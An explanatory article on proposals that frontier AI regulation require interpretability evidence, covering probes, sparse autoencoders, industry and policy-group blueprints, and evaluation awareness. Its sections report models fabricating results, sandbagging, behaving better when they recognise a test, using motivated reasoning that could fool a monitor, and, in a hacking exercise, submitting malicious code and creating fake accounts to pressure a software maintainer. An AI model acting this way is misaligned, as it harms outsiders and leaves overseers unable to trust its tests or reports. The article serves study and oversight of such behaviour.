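# Proposals to require interpretability evidence in frontier AI regulation

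## What would it mean for a regulator to ask for interpretability evidence?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Some laboratory leaders, researchers and policy groups want governments to use it in regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. (Each law defines these companies differently, by computing power, revenue or spending.) Their proposals concern interpretability evidence, meaning findings about a model's internal workings that are used to support a claim about its safety. A regulator could ask for such evidence in several ways, and what it received would depend greatly on how it asked.

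### Why a model's code does not contain its reasons

If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer wrote the code for that, and anyone with the source code can find it. A language model's abilities come from training instead. Its developers write one program that lays out a neural network and another that trains it. The training program runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the network's predictions. People can read both programs, but the model's abilities are encoded in the weights, which nobody wrote. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by almost thirty researchers, developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic,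 which makes the Claude models, repeated a colleague's phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

How a person would do a task is a poor guide to how a network does it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might use simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. They also note that some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a classifier would do well on a test made of anglers' photographs but could fail on a fish in a river, and a regulator could not tell this from its test score.

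### What internal evidence adds to a behavioural test

A behavioural test measures only what a model outputs or does. Testers might ask a model for help with a weapon, or place it in a simulated office where it has an opportunity to cheat, and record its response. This is enough to answer many questions. For example, testers can establish that a model is able to write working attack code by seeing it write some.

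Concealment is harder to test for. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which gives some information, but nobody would rely on the answer. Sharkey and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and models that tailor their answers to a user's beliefs. Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is useful to testers, but it is still model output. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text is complete and accurate.

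Interpretability evidence can help answer questions that a transcript leaves open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, describes one case. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second candidate had won decisively in its runs. The model had no means of running code, so a careful reader of the transcript could have worked out that the claim was false, but not whether the model had lost track of what it had done or was making the result up. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a trained system that describes in English the model's internal activity at one point in the text. At the words in question, the descriptions included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This suggests that the model was making the result up, but the description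 is itself text from a trained system and needs checking against other evidence. Anthropic drew a similar inference in June 2026 about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. The company's internal analyses indicated that the model represented those actions as transgressive while taking them.

Explaining a decision to the person it affects is different from explaining how a model behaves in general. Amodei gives mortgages as an area where the law requires decisions to be explainable, which rules out the use of opaque models. A refused applicant wants to know why this application failed, and "income too low for the loan" would be enough if it were true. That answer could be accurate and still not show what the model would do with the next thousand applications. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made a particular decision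 from how it solves a whole class of problems. A regulator worried about severe risks mostly needs to know the latter, because the dangerous case may be one that nobody has tried yet. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a clinician needs the features behind a single diagnosis, while a policymaker relies on summaries of the whole system.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

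As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word, and these numbers are the model's internal activity at that point. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers' questions about this activity have grown more ambitious, from whether it encodes a property, to whether a component of the model causes a behaviour, to what exact algorithm links input and output.

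A probe tests whether a model's internal activity encodes a particular concept. Researchers record that activity on examples that people have labelled, such as statements marked honest or deceptive, and use it to train a simple classifier. The classifier is often just a weighted sum, w·h + b, whose value rises when the concept is present, and it can score any new text for that concept. Probes are fairly simple to build, but they can find only concepts for which someone has collected labels. A probe may also pick up information that the model carries but never uses, so Sharkey and colleagues advise treating its result as a hypothesis that a causal experiment must confirm.

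A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers feed it the model's internal activity on a large body of text and train it to rebuild each list of numbers as a sum, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which only a few of the strengths f are nonzero. Each direction d is a feature, ideally standing for one concept. The result is a dictionary of features and a record of where each was active. People or other AI models then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A concept may therefore be present in the model but missing from the dictionary. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature dictionary into OpenAI's GPT-4, the model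 predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. To find one, they choose a task and pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They might run the model on "the capital of France is" and swap in, one part at a time, values recorded on "the capital of Italy is". The parts that matter are those whose replacement pushes the answer from Paris towards Rome. The result is a diagram of parts and connections, with a proposed role for each. In Amodei's example, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Researchers then check whether the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour and whether it has superfluous or missing parts. Hiding a goal is harder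 to define than most of the tasks studied so far, which Sharkey and colleagues caution were chosen for being simple to define. They also caution that a circuit can describe average performance well but individual cases poorly.

### Where such evidence appears now

A regulator might look for these findings in documents that frontier developers already publish. One is the safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds of dangerous capability and commits the company to regular testing against them. Another is the system card, which is published with a particular model and reports its tests, abilities and risks. The card draws on the pre-release assessment, the tests and analyses that a developer carries out before deciding whether and how to release the model. Anthropic generally tests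 several snapshots saved during training and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It runs most of these evaluations itself and engages outside evaluators for others.

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on white-box analysis, which looks at the model's internals, takes up about four. Anthropic applied the natural language autoencoder to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the analysis would probably have missed an aim that never produced a suspicious transcript. All the internal activity came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training could have changed what that snapshot contained.

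Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments. In 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### Four strengths of intervention

A government can fund interpretability research, or it can require developers to disclose their practice, give outsiders access, or produce a result. Suppose a developer tells the regulator that its new model has no hidden aim, meaning a goal the developer did not intend, which the model pursues across many situations and conceals.

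Anthropic made a similar claim in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, where it judged the chance of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" to be very low. It gave three grounds, none of which it considered sufficient alone: its current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals, its assessment had found no evidence of them, and the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment. The company also admitted that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive answer by studying the model in isolation. It compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a human. Two months later Anthropic made much the same claim for Claude Mythos Preview, while reporting rare cases of "active obfuscation" by earlier versions of that model.

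If the government only funds research, the regulator receives nothing about the model in question, though after some years it may get better tools and a clearer idea of how far to trust them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is an example of the research such funding could support. The researchers gave two open models, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen family, a series of hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles, and slipping in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They trained a sparse autoencoder on internal activity that a shared dictionary of features had left unexplained, then ranked the new features by how much their responses differed between prompts that brought out the objective and control prompts. In the dessert case, the texts that most activated the top features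 named the mousse. Suppressing such features cut the rate of the planted behaviour from 1.0 to zero, averaged over the objectives and both models. However, the researchers already knew which prompts to compare, and a regulator looking for a real hidden objective would not.

A disclosure-of-practice rule requires a developer to describe what it does without setting a level it must reach. The regulator might learn that the developer trained probes for deception, searched a dictionary of features for signs of concealed goals, and examined a certain number of transcripts from a particular snapshot. Amodei's essay favours roughly this kind of duty. An expert reader could use the description to spot gaps, such as an analysis that covered only flagged transcripts. But the developer chooses which findings to show, and unless the rule required more, it could comply by stating that it doesn't use interpretability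 at all.

In the hidden-aim case, giving outsiders access would provide the regulator with an independent opinion of the developer's claim. In 2025, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, evidence beyond what was in an earlier sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4, and METR wrote its own review. For Opus 4.6, the company said it would show some external reviewers the passages it had redacted and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. How useful an outside opinion is depends on what the reviewer was able to do. Confidential documents let a reviewer check the developer's argument, but training a fresh probe requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights or internal activity. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need this access.

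Requiring a result is the most demanding option. If a legislature demanded proof that a model has no hidden aim, Anthropic's account of what it understands suggests that no developer could supply it today. A performance-based rule, which sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company, would need a substitute for that proof. One candidate is a planted-flaw audit, in which investigators try to find a fault deliberately trained into a model and the regulator receives a score.

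The *Sabotage Risk Report* gives examples of such scores. In one related exercise, researchers used written instructions instead of training to give versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 odd behaviours, and an automated audit identified 7 out of 10. It missed a version that quietly underperformed on research, one of the behaviours a regulator would most want to catch. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained as saboteurs, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. According to Anthropic, researchers went to great lengths to make the flaw hard to find in only one of its major exercises, and the models in all of them were weaker than Opus 4.6. A good score would therefore be stronger evidence of the investigators' skill than of whether this particular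 model has an aim of its own. The audit that found 7 out of 10 was also behavioural, so a developer might reach a similar target without examining the model's internals. A regulator that wanted interpretability evidence would have to specify that in the rule.

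## Who has called for such requirements, and what exactly do they ask?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei asked governments to make AI companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models before release. He rejected requiring the tests themselves, "at least at this stage". Anthropic has since asked for much stronger powers over frontier developers, including a power to stop releases, but its main legislative framework is less specific about interpretability than the essay. Neither OpenAI nor Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, asked for interpretability evidence in the federal blueprints they published in 2026.

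### Amodei's case for disclosure

Amodei argues that trained models are opaque, so developers cannot predict harmful behaviours and struggle to rule them out. Testers can likewise discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them. Opacity also leaves people who worry about AI without proof. In 2025 Amodei knew of experiments in which models deceived people after somewhat artificial training, but of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real use. He thought such evidence was most likely to come from interpretability. If he was right, a legislature waiting for proof of danger would need better interpretability first.

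In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This evidence came from the agents' behavior, though interpretability might still help explain why they acted as they did.

In April 2025 Amodei thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the models would arrive at least three years before the reliable diagnostic tools. Anthropic's goal, as distinct from a forecast, was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei still thought the work was worthwhile,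 since each improvement in the tools lets developers find more faults. He wanted more researchers to join the field. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, which he expected to give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use part of that lead to get interpretability right.

Amodei's essay presents legislation as another way to speed up the development of interpretability tools. He did not propose requiring internal scans because the practice was so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Companies could, however, describe their safety practices, how they carry them out and how interpretability fits in. He expected companies to learn from one another's descriptions, and outsiders to see which were behaving more responsibly, which would push the others to catch up. Anthropic had already suggested a transparency rule to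 California, and Amodei thought the federal government or other countries could adopt the idea.

How much companies would learn depends on the level of detail, which Amodei does not specify. If a developer reports only that it used probes to look for deception, a competitor learns almost nothing. If it also describes the training examples, the part of the model it examined and the false alarm rate, the competitor could build similar probes.

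Pressure from outsiders requires an audience that can tell good practice from bad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers some evidence that such pressure works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. His account is plausible, but it is the recollection of an executive with a stake in the matter. It also concerns people who work in AI and can judge a technical disclosure better than most customers or journalists could.

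Anthropic stood to gain from the rule Amodei proposed. He wrote in the 2025 essay that the company would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and that it was investing in interpretability start-ups. A law requiring every developer to report on its interpretability work would draw attention to a field that Anthropic had made central from its founding. Amodei is open about the commercial motive, and tells competitors who dislike it to invest more themselves. Disclosure would also be a small burden for Anthropic, while a rule that required a particular result might have delayed its own models.

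### How Anthropic's position changed

Three months later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a list of legal disclosure duties. The largest developers would have to publish system cards and a safety framework, and certify that they were complying with the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The announcement does not mention interpretability. Anthropic opposes rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods become outdated within months. That argument is much stronger against writing a particular technique into law than against asking companies which techniques they use.

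By June 2026 Anthropic had decided that disclosure was not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Then its Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". Amodei now wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and government power to block or reverse a release.

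The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay applies to developers whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. They would have to publish system cards and, at least every six months, a risk report on their models as a whole. They would also have to have an independent evaluator examine the models and publish a review of the risk report. Anthropic offers legislators several options for dealing with dangerous models, from fines to restrictions on models already in use.

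The word "interpretability" does not appear in the framework, and Anthropic does not ask for tests of internal activity under another name. But a system card would have to summarise testing methods and results, including any from probes or sparse autoencoders. Readers should also be able to follow most of the reasoning behind a risk report from public information, so a developer that relied on internal analysis to conclude that its model had no hidden aim would have to explain that analysis, at least in outline.

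Other provisions might lead indirectly to the use of internal evidence. Developers would have to report a model that deceived them to subvert their controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. They may need to look inside the model to tell deception from a mistake. The agency could also act if an evaluator had lacked the time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation", and it might decide that a serious judgement about loss of control needs white-box access. But Anthropic promises evaluators only unredacted reports, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. It does not mention access to weights or internal activity.

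The 2026 framework omits the specific question that Amodei wanted companies to answer. Under his 2025 proposal, a developer that did not use interpretability would have had to say so or leave a conspicuous gap. Under the framework, that developer could publish a full set of behavioural tests without mentioning interpretability. Readers could not tell whether it had examined the model's internals and found nothing or had not examined them at all.

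It is unclear why Anthropic left the question out. The framework would require red teaming and penetration testing, in which people attack a company's defences to find weaknesses, so a general reluctance to write techniques into law does not fully explain the omission. Those are established practices in computer security, though, and interpretability has no comparable standing. Anthropic may have thought that a general duty to report test methods was enough. The framework does not revisit the phrase "at least at this stage", so it does not show whether the company thinks that stage has passed.

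### The leaked bill and the November principles

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The leak put the company on the defensive (Gold 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the June framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

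Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is weak in several respects. Outside evaluators would assess developers' models and practices, but the evaluators could certify themselves as qualified. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case in federal court, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

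Because of the ban on setting standards, only Congress could add a test of a model's internals under this draft. Amodei had objected to a mandate because the methods were not ready in 2025, and a regulator that could update its standards might add such a test once they improved. States could not easily fill the gap, because the bill would override state laws on frontier AI. Evaluators could still choose to examine a model's internals, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, few would volunteer for work that requires a developer to open up its model.

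Cimino conceded that the draft needed work. He said Anthropic would revise the language on state law and wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. A state could then, in principle, require evaluators to know how to examine a model's internals.

At the end of November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". As Stanton (2026) summarises them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, none of the principles directly requires anyone to look inside a model. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations licensed by them, would test the models. Companies would also have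 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety evaluators with access much like an employee's. The last two principles would limit how far AI systems can improve their own successors and how fast the whole industry advances.

This programme is stronger than the leaked draft because it brings back the idea of licensing evaluators and would let the government block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. It also responds to the race that Amodei described in 2025, when he doubted that even companies in democracies could slow down and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A slower pace would give interpretability researchers more time to catch up, though it would not by itself make companies spend that time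 on interpretability.

### What OpenAI, Google and ARI propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title that reproduces OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision, concludes that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

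OpenAI does not request interpretability evidence in its proposal, but it lists misalignment and loss of control among the risks that companies should evaluate. Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measurement. Interpretability researchers could help develop one, and OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI fund outside organisations that develop evaluation methods.

In one provision, however, for systems that the government uses, OpenAI wants evaluators to assess the system as deployed, with its safeguards, "rather than the underlying model in isolation". This makes sense for misuse, since a filter may stop a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise give. It helps less with a model that is hiding something, because such a model might be trying to get around those safeguards.

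Google has proposed an independent body called the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says it would have industry backing and federal oversight, and could set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, industry would fund FARO, and its governing body would include both industry and independent representatives. Frazier and Walker (2026), in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, liken it to FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Whether FARO's auditors examined the inside of models would depend on the standards it set. Its technical staff might understand interpretability better than a government department would, but companies that had invested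 little in the field would have a say in whether the standards required it.

ARI wants the government to write the standards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which ARI published in August 2026, proposes that each developer's safety framework meet binding federal minimums and that government examiners test the models and inspect the company's practices. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on unspecified criteria, and argues that clear rules would replace this arrangement. For each risk, developers would explain how they evaluate it and why those techniques are sufficient. They would also set the thresholds at which they must respond, "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results". A high score on a deception probe might count as an evaluation result, but ARI does not say. It would be harder to base a threshold on a worrying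 pattern in a model's internal activity that was not accompanied by bad behaviour.

Even so, a regulator could add an interpretability requirement more easily under ARI's plan than under Anthropic's draft bill or OpenAI's blueprint. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle, drawing on independent safety research, and could raise the minimum once one developer had demonstrated a stronger measure. If Anthropic produced a reliable internal test for deception, for example, its competitors might soon have to match it. The duty to explain why a technique is sufficient could matter before any such requirement existed. A developer that relied on behavioural tests alone to rule out loss of control would have to defend that choice to an examiner, who could ask how the developer had ruled out the possibility that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

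| Who asks | Of whom | For what | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 | AI companies | Disclosure of safety practices, including the use of interpretability before release | Duty to disclose, but no duty to run internal tests |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Largest developers, for example with about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending | Public safety framework and system card | Self-certification, with a ban on false statements |
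| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP that also pass a revenue or spending threshold | Risk tests, system cards, regular risk reports, independent evaluation | Civil penalties, with options for blocking deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026, according to Hashim | Frontier developers | Assessment by outside evaluators, who may certify themselves | Commerce Department must persuade a court to block a model |
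| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on pace | Government power to block releases, training and internal use |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI evaluation before release, transparency reports, yearly audits | Mandatory evaluation, but no power to block |
| Google, June 2026, according to Walker | Developers of the most advanced models | Compliance with an industry-backed body's standards, and audits | Voluntary audits under federal oversight |
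| ARI, August 2026 | Developers at or above 10²⁶ FLOP that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Safety frameworks that meet federal minimums, and government examination | Penalties, and emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have to obey the rules they propose, and any of them could lose money if a regulator demanded evidence the company could not produce. Amodei has said that Anthropic intends to back its June 2026 proposals with substantial funding. Khan thinks the companies' most lasting influence is over measurement. Congress might pass a neutral law, but whoever defines the benchmarks decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants frontier developers to help CAISI define them. Similarly, a company that helped decide which interpretability tests counted could favour the ones its own models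 pass.

### Evidence for auditors and insurers

Sengupta and co-authors go further than any of these blueprints. They want interpretability to supply the evidence for audits, certification and insurance. A developer might then need findings about its model's internals to get a certificate or an insurance policy, even if no law required them.

Insurers would have some reason to be interested. Both Anthropic and ARI hold that compliance with their proposed rules should not protect a developer from liability, so a company could follow every rule and still face an enormous claim. But to set a premium, an insurer would want to know how often a method misses real faults and how often it raises false alarms. Planted-flaw audits come closest to providing these figures, but an insurer could not safely base a premium on the few exercises in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*.

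## What can interpretability show about a model before it is released?

Behavioural tests are less reliable at predicting how a model will act once people are using it if the model can recognise a test, because its good behaviour may depend on recognising it. This is why an insurer or a regulator might need interpretability evidence as well. Anthropic has begun to measure that dependence by examining models' internal activity. It has also altered this activity so that nothing in it represents the situation as a test, to see how the models then behave.

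### Models that notice the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it then usually did, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

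*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such behaviour was. Each exercise had a permitted target, but the model could also attack outsiders, such as open-source maintainers. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

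| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
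| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5's zero seems much more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting the test.

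Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. If it treats the people it is attacking as characters in a simulation, it may not treat the attack as harmful, and the test will then overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. The same belief can be dangerous when it is false. In four incidents that Anthropic found in its own cybersecurity evaluations, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

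Asking the model would not have reliably told the testers whether it would attack. AISI tested this by replaying the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and AISI edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when AISI let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. AISI then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples.

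Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when AISI asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, interviewing Mythos 5 would have been a poor way to predict what it would do.

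The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Mythos 5 noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. AISI listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators call this motivated reasoning. It could mislead a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the reasoning excused the conduct.

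Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the written reasoning and answers of the model they were investigating. They had no clear way to verify either. An investigator with white-box access could compare both with the internal activity that produced them.

### What happens when the suspicion is removed

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 already covered evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The simplest way to measure this is to count the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but that misses any recognition the model does not write down. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. The company searched the model's internal activity for unspoken awareness, then suppressed what it found and checked whether the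 model's behaviour changed.

In a common version of this experiment, researchers collect two sets of texts that are alike except that one set resembles tests and the other ordinary use. They record the model's internal activity on both and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activity on tests) − (average activity on ordinary use)

The result, v, is a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". The researchers then run the model on a behavioural test and subtract a multiple of v from its activity h as it works, giving h − αv. If the model behaves worse than before, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. They also need to repeat the run with random directions of the same size, because any disturbance to a network can degrade its behaviour. In Anthropic's best-known intervention of this kind, as Amodei recounts, researchers instead amplified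 a feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, in one Claude model, which then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

The experiment gave a worrying result for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic also released in April 2026. The technology site All Things How reports that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the model's main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. But when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models.

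UK AISI's behavioural tests that month measured how often models actively continued acts of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 therefore had the best sabotage score, even though its honesty seemed to depend most on noticing tests. These results do not contradict each other, because sabotage and deception are different behaviours. But a regulator who had seen only the sabotage results would have had less reason to question Opus 4.7. AISI itself urged caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

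The rise in deception is not a reliable forecast of how Opus 4.7 behaves with customers, because the direction v may represent more than the recognition of tests. Staged scenes often contain a temptation to do wrong, so v could also represent some of the model's general wariness, and subtracting it would then make the model less careful everywhere. Subtracting random directions as a control does not rule this out. A better control would be to suppress v during tasks that the model plainly treats as real. If its behaviour worsened there too, recognition of tests could not be the whole explanation.

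The finding gave readers of the system card a reason for doubt that the behavioural tests had not, but it apparently did not affect the release. All Things How reports that Anthropic said the result needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section. The review mentioned the time pressure, the open questions about evaluation awareness, and the smaller amount of evidence from internal use than for some earlier models.

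The same method could help answer the question AISI left open in October. With white-box access, AISI could suppress Opus 5.5's recognition of alignment tests and see whether its attack rate stayed at zero. It could also suppress GPT-6 Astra's representation of a simulated world. If that model's attack rate then fell well below 32%, it had probably been attacking partly because it represented its victims as fictional.

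### What the written reasoning leaves out

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model did not always put into words. The website Digital Applied (2026) gives the card's figures for coding tasks during training in which the model had a strong opportunity to game the grader. In about 24% of these episodes, interpretability tools detected an awareness of being graded, which the model almost never wrote down. Anthropic classed 6% as actively exploitative. The effect was on how the model presented its work, for example by hedging or by stressing that it had done as asked, and not on the code itself.

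A regulator would want to know the tools' false alarm rate before relying on the 24% figure. Suppose the tools caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one in ten clean episodes. If p is the share of episodes that are real cases, the tools would flag p + 0.1(1 − p) of all episodes. Setting this equal to 0.24 gives a true share of about 16%, which would still be a serious finding but is a third lower than the reported figure.

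The figure also affects how to read AISI's finding that Mythos 5 wrote about a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. The two rates are not comparable, because being graded on code differs from being tested for alignment. But a model that can recognise a grader without mentioning it may well recognise an alignment test without mentioning it, so the 2% is best treated as a minimum for how often Mythos 5 suspected a test.

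The June card's finding that Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive was a warning about the kind of fault that AISI found a month later, but it did not indicate how often the fault would appear. Anthropic still judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later simulated runs, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The June analysis also cannot establish whether Mythos 5 registered its attack on the maintainer as wrong, because it covered different episodes.

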